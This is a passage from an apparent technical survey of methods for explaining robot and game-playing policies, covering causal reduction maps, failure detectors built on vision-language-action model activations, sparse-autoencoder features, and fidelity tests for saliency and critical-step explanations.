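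The full turn is the most conspicuous part of such an episode, but it may be the best option left once the pendulum has tipped too far for the weak motor to pull it back. The error that an engineer needs to correct comes earlier, when the pendulum is still nearly upright.

This advice has better support than the finding about policy A's swing direction, because it concerns the variable that Kekić and colleagues shifted. Their random shifts included both positive and negative torque, and the map summarizes their effect on the return. However, each shift lasted one time step and was independent of the next. Nobody tested whether the pendulum stayed up when policy B ran with a steady negative torque added near the top.

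The shifts were also large for this motor. The omega map's scale runs from about −7.7 to 7.5, although the torque stays between −2 and 2. If that scale covers all 7.5 million individual shifts, their standard deviation was about 1.5, and roughly one in six was larger than the motor's maximum torque. The simulator presumably cuts the shifted torque off at the limit, in which case a shift of −5 always produces the full negative torque, whatever the policy commanded. The pendulum maps may therefore partly describe how the policy recovers from having its commands overridden.

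### The table tennis arm: timing and reach

The tau map for the table tennis arm has a separate panel for each state variable and action. Joint 0 is the main axis for swinging the racket, and its panel contains two important regions before contact. In the first region, high returns go with swinging the arm back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives. In the second, low returns go with swinging the arm forward too early.

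Joints 1 and 2 affect the height and reach of the racket. Around contact, their contributions are highest near an angle of $\pi/4$ (45 degrees), which holds the racket relatively high and far out. Contributions are lowest at larger angles, where the racket is lower and closer to the robot's base.

The panels for the ball show which shots are difficult. Balls that travel further towards the outside edge of the table or bounce closer to the net lower $Z$.

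Kekić and colleagues compared these results with the positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket. More balls passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outside than on the inside. This agrees well with the panels for joints 1 and 2, since balls would pass above a racket that is too low and outside one that is too close to the base.

The misses are weaker evidence about which balls are difficult. If the racket is too far in, a ball can pass on the outside of it without going near the edge of the table. The plot also contains no successful returns, so it can't show whether the arm misses a larger share of wide balls than of central ones. Testing this claim requires a miss rate for each region of the table, which one could calculate from the ten million episodes. This test is particularly important for the ball because Kekić and colleagues didn't shift its position,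 and the map can give an unshifted variable the wrong sign.

The finding about joint 0 also needs a further check. Swinging early might lower the return, or the policy might swing early mainly at balls that are difficult anyway. One could test which is true by launching identical balls in the simulator and delaying the swing in half of the episodes.

Turning any of this into a correction would take some work, because the policy controls muscle pressures, not joint angles. Someone who knows that the arm should swing forward later still has to work out which pressures to change and when. The omega map covers those pressures, but Kekić and colleagues base their conclusions about table tennis on the tau map.

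The size of the effects is also unclear from the printed numbers. The color scales of the six panels for joints 0 to 2 and the ball's position have limits between 0.001 and 0.01, so the same shade can mean a contribution ten times larger in one panel than in another. In the high-level model, raising $Z$ by 1 raises the return by 0.0013. If all six variables moved from the worst value on their color scales to the best at all 150 time steps, the predicted return would rise by less than 0.01, which is negligible when the return can differ by more than 1 between a miss and a perfect shot. Perhaps the plots use rescaled values, or the color scales cut off the extremes. The share of the return's variance that $Z$ accounts for would show how much the effects matter.

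### What a linear reduction finds on the same policies

Kekić and colleagues also fitted linear TCR to all three policies. They compared the results by inspecting the maps:

| Policy | Linear TCR | nTCR |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, policy A | Mostly negative weights for angle and torque in the second half of the maps, no clear pattern before | Clockwise swings from the right do better than counterclockwise swings from the left |
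| Pendulum, policy B | More negative torque would help | More negative torque would help |
| Table tennis | The largest weights occur just before and during contact | Particular joint angles and ball positions go with high or low returns |

For policy B, the linear method, which needs less computation, was good enough because the best correction is a change in one direction, which a single weight can represent. However, the linear tau map has its strongly negative torque weights at the start of the episode, while the nonlinear omega map shows the greatest benefit later. This isn't a contradiction, because the maps are of different kinds, but the results agree more on the direction of the correction than on its timing.

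For policy A, linear TCR missed the difference between the two kinds of swing. Kekić and colleagues interpret its negative weights at late time steps as a sign that departures from the upright position lower the return, but a linear map can't represent a drop in both directions. A negative weight on the angle lowers the predicted return for leaning left and raises it for leaning right, which, if anything, suggests that the two sides differ.

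Some of the difficulty may come from the choice of variable. The policy receives the cosine and sine of the angle, while the maps use the angle itself. The cosine is 1 when the pendulum is upright and −1 when it hangs down, so a single positive weight on it would penalize departures from upright on both sides. The angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ at the lowest point, so a linear map gives opposite contributions to two almost identical positions there. This could be one reason the early weights form no stable pattern. The curves in nTCR don't have this problem because each range of angles has its own weights. Linear TCR with the policy's original inputs would have been a fairer comparison.

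In table tennis, linear TCR correctly found the decisive period, but it gives only one average direction for each variable at each step. The preferred angle of joints 1 and 2 is the best case for using curves. If both smaller and larger angles are worse than 45 degrees, a single weight can't show where the best angle is, as with the angle $x_2$ in the two-angle example. Kekić and colleagues use the ball's bounce as an example of what linear TCR would miss, which is less convincing because "closer to the net is harder" is a trend in one direction. A linear map could also represent the basic timing of joint 0, with negative weights while the arm should be back and positive weights once it should be forward.

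### Comparisons and tests that are still missing

Kekić and colleagues did not run StateMask, saliency maps or Shapley values on these policies, so there is no quantitative evidence on whether nTCR finds more than those methods or is more reliable. They compared nTCR with linear TCR only visually. A simple numerical test would be to compare how well the two maps predict the returns of held-out episodes, especially episodes with shifts of a different size.

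The three policies are also a small and favorable sample. Each receives at most a few dozen known measurements and uses a small network (the table tennis policy has one hidden layer of 380 units). The two pendulum policies, which have different flaws, show that nTCR can find such flaws, but not how many it would miss. One could measure this by building known faults into a set of policies and checking whether people who don't know which policy has which fault can identify them from the maps.

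Nobody appears to have repeated either case study. Later work on learning causal abstractions has mostly discussed the linear method. Saulus and colleagues, for example, contrast it with their own approach because TCR builds its high-level model around one chosen outcome, whereas they look for hidden factors without choosing one first.

A benchmark from July 2026 suggests adding a test that intervenes on the variables an explanation leaves out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) collected ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then deliberately broke either the system or the explanation. Of the more than thirty metrics they tried, only causal metrics reliably told the valid explanations from the invalid ones, and only if they also intervened on the omitted variables. They name linear TCR among the methods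 that largely take the relevant variables as given and don't test whether the rest are inert.

This criticism applies only partly to the robot studies, where all the recorded state variables and actions go into the tau map. But readers will still ignore the blank areas of a heat map. To test whether that is safe, one could disturb a joint at a time when its panel is blank and check that the return stays the same.

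Kekić and colleagues also did not retrain or adjust a policy to see whether following the maps improves it. In a paper from the same month, *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery*, Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz (2026) did act on the recommendations of a related method. They simulated a robot that carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. Five parameters describe each plan: two coordinates for where the robot stands at the counter, two for where it stands at the table, and the choice of arm. When a plan fails, the program identifies one parameter as the main cause and recommends a range of values for the next attempt. Following these recommendations reduced the number of failed attempts by 10.3% compared with drawing a new plan at random from the same planner. With a planner that the researchers had deliberately made worse,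 the reduction was 37%.

These numbers measure whether the advice is useful, not necessarily whether the diagnosis is right. The program learned from 1,742 successful runs and no failures, so the parameter it identifies as the cause of a failure is roughly the one whose value is least typical of success. The problem is also much easier than explaining a policy that acts at every time step, because the robot chooses its five parameters before it moves.

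A comparable test for policy B would take little compute, because the pendulum simulation runs quickly. One could add a small negative torque whenever the pendulum is near the top, run a few thousand new episodes, and count how often it still falls.

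## What can be explained when the robot acts from camera images?

Policy B's map can be used to find a correction because its inputs are torque and angle. Many current policies act from camera images and have no such readable inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, compared with the table tennis arm's 22 state variables. With 32 bumps per number and 150 time steps, an nTCR map would need about 720 million weights. The main problem, which more computing power wouldn't solve, is that a pixel has no fixed meaning. It may show a bowl in one frame and the table in the next, so a curve for its brightness would be useless for correcting a grasp. Changing one pixel also doesn't correspond to any change in the scene, since moving a bowl by a centimeter changes many pixels at once.

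The policies are also much larger. OpenVLA, a VLA that several research groups have examined, has seven billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as the policy of the table tennis robot Ace.

Researchers can work around the difficulty by treating everything the camera shows as a single input and testing when a policy makes good use of it. They can also look inside the network for quantities that people can name, such as whether the gripper is near the bowl.

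### Swapping policies for ten time steps

Many robots with cameras also receive proprioception, which means measurements of their own body. Earlier studies disagreed about whether this information helps. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied policies that receive the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* Across eight simulated tasks, policies with camera images alone succeeded in 72.6% of attempts on average, compared with 62.8% for policies with both inputs.

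To find out when the second kind of policy goes wrong, they used a task in which an arm picks up a part and fits it onto a base:

1. Let the vision-only policy control the arm.
2. During one window of ten time steps, give the same observations to the policy that also receives proprioception, and execute its actions instead.
3. Return control to the vision-only policy and record whether the attempt succeeds.
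4. Repeat this with windows in other phases of the task.

The swap made little difference while the arm kept moving in one direction. Success dropped noticeably when the window fell in a phase where the arm changes its motion and has to find its target, such as when it locates the base or fits the part onto it.

This test disrupts the robot less than StateMask's random actions do, because the substitute is a competent policy that never outputs wild commands. But it replaces the whole policy rather than one input, so a drop in performance shows only that the second policy acts worse at that moment. Neglecting the image is one possible reason. A more direct test would keep one policy and feed it an outdated image for ten steps.

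In a separate test, Lu and colleagues took the policy with both inputs, froze the part of its network that processes images, and trained a new output stage that used only that part's output. The resulting policy succeeded in 61% of assembly attempts, while a policy trained only on images from the start succeeded in about 83%. The policy with both inputs had apparently learned less from its camera than the image-only policy had.

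### Why gripper readings can crowd out vision

Lu and colleagues explain this by how the network trains. Leaving out a shared final layer, the predicted action $\hat a$ is the sum of a contribution $p$ from proprioception and a contribution $v$ from vision. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat a$ and the expert's action $a$. For a weight $\omega_v$ in the vision part, the gradient is

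$$\frac{\partial (\hat a - a)^2}{\partial \omega_v} = 2\,(p + v - a)\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and both contributions start at 0. If the proprioceptive part quickly learns to output 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1, and the gradient for the vision part falls to a tenth of its initial value. The vision part then learns slowly, even if it could have predicted the action better in new situations.

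The network usually learns to use proprioception before camera images because the signal is simpler. When a gripper closes, one number falls steadily, while the image changes only slightly. During a steady movement, the gripper's recent positions also predict the next action well. But they contain no information about where the object is, and its starting position changes with each test. As with the brake light on the dashboard, the network relies on whichever input fits the recordings most easily.

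Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), weakens the updates to the proprioceptive part. An algorithm first divides each demonstration into stretches of consistent motion. A small network then estimates the probability $\rho$ that a time step belongs to a transition between stretches. The higher $\rho$ is, the more GAP reduces the proprioceptive gradient, during the first 50 of 100 passes through the training data. (The printed formula multiplies the update by $0.3(1-\rho)$, which would slow proprioceptive learning even during steady motion. The paper's discussion of this setting fits $1 - 0.3\rho$ better.)

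| Test | Images only | Images and proprioception | Both inputs, with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks, average | 72.6% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Assembly, objects in unfamiliar positions | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| Six tasks on real robots | 76 of 120 | 52 of 120 | 99 of 120 |
| Octo, a VLA, on four simulated tasks | 83% | 73% | 90% |

With GAP, swapping policies for ten steps also did much less damage during transitions. The results strongly support the idea that proprioception can crowd out vision, but they are weaker evidence that the timing of GAP's adjustment matters. According to the pseudocode, GAP averages $\rho$ over each batch of 128 training samples. If batches mix samples from all phases, this average barely changes from one batch to the next, so GAP would slow proprioceptive learning almost uniformly.

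The balance between inputs may differ in other policies. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang report that vision dominates in the three policies they studied. They used more than 25,000 episodes, and part of their method was to insert internal activity from one run into another.

### Detecting failure from internal activations

A window test can show when a policy uses its camera badly, but not what the policy failed to recognize in the image. Some of that information may be in the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. For example, *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, studies how well linear functions of the activations can recover quantities relevant to the robot's actions.

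The activations can also reveal that an attempt is failing. In *SAFE* (2025), researchers plotted a VLA's last-layer activations in two dimensions and found that failed attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the failure zone. In one attempt, the activations moved into this zone after the robot dropped a pot. The paper's detector is a small network that turns these activations, up to the current step, into a failure score. It trains on whole attempts labeled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a failed attempt went wrong.

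The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On tasks missing from its training data, SAFE averaged 0.78 across four simulated test settings, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE added less than a millisecond to each decision.

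The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, but a robot needs one. SAFE sets the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successes to limit the share of future successes that trigger an alarm. This limit is guaranteed only if future successes resemble past ones. SAFE calibrates on familiar tasks, so the limit may not hold on a new task.

An operator can use a score from SAFE to decide when to stop the robot, but the score doesn't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

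### What a sparse autoencoder does

Answering such a question requires separating the quantities that an activation contains. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number in the activation mixes several quantities and rarely has a clear meaning by itself. This mixing is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. *Llama Scope* (2024), which applies the technique to a language model, describes its two parts. An encoder calculates which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder rebuilds the original activation from them. A feature is a direction $u_i$ in the space of activations, and $\alpha_i \geq 0$ is its strength. For an activation $x$, the reconstruction and the training loss are

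$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

For example, suppose an activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$ and three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two features can rebuild the activation with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. If the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ occurs whenever the gripper is about to close, the third feature tracks that decision by itself.

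Training requires no labels, so the features come without names. Someone still has to find out what each one means.

### How MIND names features and explains an alarm

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, combine failure detection with named features in a method called MIND. For OpenVLA, it works as follows:

1. Record the activations of one layer while the policy runs. The layer produces a separate vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, which is a patch of the image, a piece of the instruction or a part of the coming action.
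2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on these vectors. About 50 features are active in each vector.
3. List possible names in advance. Some describe states, such as "gripper near bowl", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each is true.
4. Give a feature a name if the name is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and if the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the name is true. If several names qualify, choose the one that the feature covers best.
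5. Repeat the test on new episodes, including a task that played no part in the earlier steps, and count only the names that pass again.
6. For decisions about movement, hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs and check whether the arm moves accordingly.
7. Train an alarm on the named features, using their current activity, their average activity over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often they switch on and off.

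In the basic version, the alarm score $s$ is a weighted sum of these measurements $z_j$. The difference from the average score of successful frames, $\bar s$, therefore splits exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and has been active in 60% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%. It then adds 1 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and has been active in none of the recent frames instead of the usual 50%, it adds 1.5. MIND would report both, and a language model would turn them into a short note.

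This can distinguish errors that look the same in the robot's behavior. A gripper may close short of a bowl because the policy misjudged the distance. But if "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND attributes the error to a decision to close too early.

Such a conclusion depends on a feature being inactive, which the naming rule makes hard to interpret. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive in 19 of 20 frames in which the robot holds the bowl. Other features with the same name may be active in some of those frames, but inactivity doesn't prove that the policy failed to represent the grasp. On one set of tasks, the autoencoder's reconstruction also left about a fifth of the variance in OpenVLA's activations unexplained, and the policy may represent the seemingly missing quantity in that unexplained part.

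An autoencoder might find nameable patterns in any network that receives camera images, so Ahmed and colleagues also trained one on a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights as a control. None of that autoencoder's features could be given a name that held on new episodes, and neither could individual neurons, raw activation values or random directions in the trained OpenVLA. The named features therefore reflect something that OpenVLA learned.

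The comparison with an untrained network is less clear for $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA with one network that processes images and language and another that produces the actions. On a real robot, Ahmed and colleagues fitted linear functions to recover the same kinds of states and decisions. The AUROC was 0.51 in an untrained copy of the action network, but 0.87 in an untrained copy of the image and language network, because the camera images and joint readings still pass through it. Recovering a state from a network therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to use it.

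### How well the named features detect and explain failures

Ahmed and colleagues compared the alarm with one that reads the full activations, using the same labels and the same method for setting the threshold. They did not compare MIND with SAFE itself.

| Policy and task | AUROC, full activations | AUROC, named features | False alarms, full / named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% / 3% |
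| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% / 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% / 5% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4% / 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3% / 2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% / 3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% / 13% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% / 0% |

The simulated test of $\pi_{0.5}$ included 77 failures and 88 successes, which form 6,776 pairs of one failure and one success. An AUROC of 0.991 means that the alarm ranked about 61 of these pairs wrongly, compared with about 81 for the full activations. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so the two performed about equally well. The halving of false alarms is also a small difference, about three episodes instead of five. Restricting the alarm to named features reduced its accuracy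 little or not at all, which is a more useful result than the drop in false alarms.

For $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, however, the alarm on named features used decision trees instead of a weighted sum, so its score doesn't split exactly into contributions. The OpenVLA results are better evidence that one score can be used for both detection and explanation, because the basic alarm also matched the full activations there, within the uncertainty.

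Failed attempts in simulation often run until a time limit, so an alarm could do well just by detecting long attempts. Ahmed and colleagues checked this with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt lasts longer than 95% of successes. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the median delay between the start of the failure and the alarm was 158 steps with this rule and 10 with the named features.

The two real-robot results are compatible with guessing. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings show little of each failure. Variants of the alarm reached 0.84 and 0.70, but only 8 successes were available for each task.

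Explaining the failures was harder than detecting them. The notes gave the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, while a simple rule using the same features was correct in 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a list of names that doesn't cover the phases needed to tell the failures apart.

### Holding a feature fixed to move the arm

A feature that is active before the arm moves left might cause the movement or merely accompany it. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by fixing single features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value in simulated episodes. They tested 14 cases in OpenVLA, each a movement or rotation in one direction on one set of tasks. In 12 cases, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing other features or adding random directions barely changed the share. In the other two cases, both downward movements, it rose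 from about 35% to 68% and 54%.

Other researchers have steered VLAs in similar ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* describes internal directions related to how fast and which way a robot moves, and uses them to influence a physical arm and simulated ones.

In $\pi_{0.5}$, a feature can predict an action well even though increasing the feature makes that action less likely. One feature was named for movement in the positive $x$ direction, and the name was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature was active. Yet fixing this feature reduced the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues also used labels to fit directions that predict the same decision, and these too pointed against the direction that would cause it, so the autoencoder is not the source of the reversal.

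This affects how to read MIND's notes, because the 14 cases did not include closing the gripper, and Ahmed and colleagues did not fix state features such as "gripper near bowl". The two features in the early-closure example have names that predict well, but nobody has shown by fixing them that OpenVLA acts through them.

### Are most features memorized?

A feature that responds only to one kitchen scene from the training data can't explain much about the policy's behavior elsewhere. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most features are this narrow. They call a feature general if it responds to the same event in many different episodes, and memorized if it is tied to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. In one layer of a $\pi_{0.5}$ model trained further on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark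 with 40 tasks, they classed 98.4% of features as memorized. The share was 94.9% with DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot recordings, and 99.6% in OpenVLA.

One of the general features was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. Strengthening it made the robot hover there without picking the object up. Strengthening another, which was active while the robot carried an object, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

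The percentages depend on an automatic classifier, which Swann and colleagues fitted to just 30 hand-labeled features for each dataset. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

$$P = \sigma\left(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is above 0.5 for positive inputs. The other symbols are the average number of times the feature switches on per active episode ($o$), the share of episodes in which it is active ($c$), its average peak strength ($a$), and the share of an episode for which it stays on each time ($\ell$).

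A feature that switches on once in every episode, when the robot completes its task, has $o = 1$ and $c = 1$. If its peak strength is 0.5 and it lasts for 10% of the episode, $P$ is about 0.43, so the classifier labels it memorized even though it responds to the same event in every episode. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features, and that some features active only at the start or end of episodes don't fit their two categories. They rely more on comparisons between datasets, in which more varied training data led to more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four measures to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future images.

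Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high percentages result from how Swann and colleagues prepared the data. Averaging all tokens at a time step into one vector mixes hundreds of image patches with a few words, which can hide a signal in only one token. MIND keeps the tokens separate, uses a larger set of features and tests each name on new episodes.

MIND finds some general features, but too few to refute the claim that most features are memorized. In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 decision features and between 13 and 28 state features kept their names at new starting positions. That is at most 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4%, about the same share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The rest could be memorized, or general but missing from the list of names. MIND also changed several parts of the procedure at once, so its results don't show how much averaging the tokens matters. Swann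 and colleagues also tried separate tokens and found the features generally less interpretable.

### Moving the arm and deciding the outcome

The weights in MIND's alarm come from comparing failed and successful attempts, so they show which features accompany failure. Holding a feature fixed shows whether it affects the arm. Neither method shows that the feature's ordinary activity determined whether an attempt succeeded, just as an arrow on a road sign can determine a turn without affecting the total reward.

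Holding one feature of $\pi_{0.5}$ at a fixed value pushed the arm in the positive $x$ direction and reduced task success from 100% to zero. But a constant sideways push would probably defeat almost any grasp, so this result doesn't show that the feature causes failures without intervention. A fairer test would change the feature by an amount that occurs naturally, only during the steps to which the explanation attributes the failure, and count how many otherwise identical attempts then succeed.

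In the early-closure example, suppressing "gripper closing next" for a few steps might give the arm time to reach the bowl. But if the arm was heading for the wrong place, the gripper would close later and still miss the bowl.

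## How can one tell whether such an explanation is right?

Few evaluations of explanations are as direct as delaying the gripper's closing and counting how many attempts then succeed. Most use one of the following tests:

| What researchers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize the actions at the steps marked as critical | The return depends on what the robot does during those steps | Which variable mattered, and which other actions would have worked |
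| Change an object or variable in the simulator | The policy responds to it as the explanation predicts | Whether the response affects the return, unless someone measures that too |
| Randomize the network's weights and explain it again | The explanation depends on what the network learned | Whether it describes this correctly |
| Ask people which explanation they prefer | The explanation is plausible | Whether it is true of this policy |
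| Apply the method to a system with known causes | The method can find causes of that kind | Whether it can find them in a trained robot policy |

### The fidelity test for time steps

Guo and colleagues, who developed EDGE, designed the test that later work on critical time steps has mostly reused. Because a changed action alters every later state, they run the episode again instead of editing the recording:

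1. Take the steps that the explanation ranks highest, up to a chosen number $K$, and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
3. Execute random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the policy finish the episode, and record the change $d$ in the return.

If the run has length $l$, the episode has length $L$ and the largest possible change in return is $d_{\max}$, the fidelity score is

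$$F = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

Cheng and colleagues use this version, in which a higher score is better. (Guo and colleagues use the opposite sign.) For example, if a run covers 10% of the episode and randomizing that run changes the return by 20% of the maximum, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Cheng and colleagues tested 500 episodes for each of their ten tasks, with $K$ set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated everything three times. StateMask scored higher than EDGE, the lazy-gap and Value-max in every task and at every setting. A related experiment gives a better idea of the differences. Cheng and colleagues forced the agents to act randomly at the steps that each method ranked highest, and measured how many percentage points the win rate fell:

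| Task | Share of steps randomized | StateMask | EDGE | Lazy-gap | Value-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| Pong | 30% | 86.9 | 71.1 | 62.6 | 70.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 35.9 | 2.6 | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 61.9 | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10% | 28.4 | 10.5 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30% | 74.1 | 37.3 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

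StateMask's advantage is large in Pong but disappears in the two humanoid tasks once the actions at 30% of the steps are randomized. At that level, the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass probably loses nearly every time, whichever of the three better methods chose the steps. The table has no row for steps chosen at random, so it doesn't show how much any method improves on random selection. *RICE* (2024), which builds on StateMask, includes this comparison in its version of the fidelity test.

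EDGE's results vary between papers. Guo and colleagues reported that the runner lost 35.1 points when 30 steps chosen by EDGE were randomized, while in Cheng and colleagues' experiment it lost only 11.7 even when 30% of the steps were randomized. Maliha and Hougen later found that reward in Pong fell slightly more with EDGE's steps than with StateMask's (13.1% against 12.4%), which reverses the order in the table. The policies and procedures differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. Maliha and Hougen's baselines also warrant caution, because on one measure each has exactly the same value in all four tasks.

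The score has a weakness in games that end in a win or a loss, where randomizing a run often doesn't change the result. Then $|d|$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the average depends on how the code handles these episodes.

The absolute value causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a policy wins half of its games by luck, and randomizing an early run makes no difference to its chance of winning. The replayed game will still end differently from the recorded one about half the time, and the test will count each difference as evidence that the run was critical. A simple control would be to replay the episode to the same point, let the policy itself act during the run, and subtract the resulting average change.

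Guo and colleagues acknowledge that using several runs instead of only the longest could improve the test. In a simulator, one could also try every window. A 200-step episode contains only 181 windows of 20 steps, so replaying each one 100 times takes 18,100 replays. This would show whether any method had found the most damaging window.

### Random actions in training and in the test

StateMask has an advantage in this test because its mask network is trained to find the steps where random actions don't change the return, which is the effect the test measures. EDGE learns from ordinary episodes, and the value-based methods use value estimates that were not designed to predict the effect of random actions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a second form of the test, which perturbs the unimportant steps and checks that performance stays about the same. If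 the perturbation consists of random actions, this second form checks almost exactly what StateMask is trained to achieve.

Training and the original test overlap only partly, because training randomizes the unimportant steps and the test randomizes the important ones. For the robot with two chances to grasp a cup, a mask may protect only the second grasp. Randomizing that grasp alone changes nothing, so this explanation would fail the test. StateMask's high scores are therefore a real result, and they are useful to an engineer who wants to know when random commands would do the most damage. They don't show that StateMask is best at finding the steps where a slight error, a delayed command or a steady push matters. Testing that would require repeating the comparison with those disturbances.

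Research on saliency maps suggests that the ranking could change. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five kinds of map for agents that play video games from the screen. The test covers the whole screen and then uncovers about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a high score.

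One of the methods, Occlusion Sensitivity, makes its maps by covering patches of the screen and measuring how the output changes. In Pac-Man, with black patches, it scored 3.08 when the test also covered the screen in black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random pixel values instead, it scored 0.54, while random maps scored 0.85. Switching the method to gray patches raised its score on the random-pixel test to 2.98, but its score on the black test fell to about the level of random maps. So the same method could score best or no better than random maps, depending on whether the test altered the image in a similar way.

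### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Someone has to interpret a saliency map before it can explain a policy, even if the map scores well. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

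Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing the state of the game instead of individual pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and good players open a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it, so the highlight depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

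The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score, perhaps because the agent used it to track its position in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, while the highlight on the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

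"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't confirm them. The Amidar result is a little more favorable to the maps than this suggests. The maps had highlighted the score, and changing the score did make the agent play worse, but the maps didn't show which changes would do harm.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. It looked convincing on video, but over 1,000 frames the correlations between distance and salience for the five enemies were weak and differed in sign. Moving the enemies closer or further away had no clear effect either. Measuring the recorded frames alone would have been enough to cast doubt on this claim.

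Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. The comparison with an untrained copy of OpenVLA follows the same logic. The maps from one method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little after the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. This happened because the method's formula combined the changes in the outputs for all actions. Using only the output for the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

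No method did best in every version of the fidelity test. SARFA, a method designed for reinforcement learning, was best at finding what made the chosen action better than the others, while Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding what affected the estimated value of the state. For example, every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going. When the test measured the advantage of the chosen action and used random pixel values, none of the methods with their original settings beat random maps in Frostbite or Space Invaders.

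### Why matching intuition is not correctness

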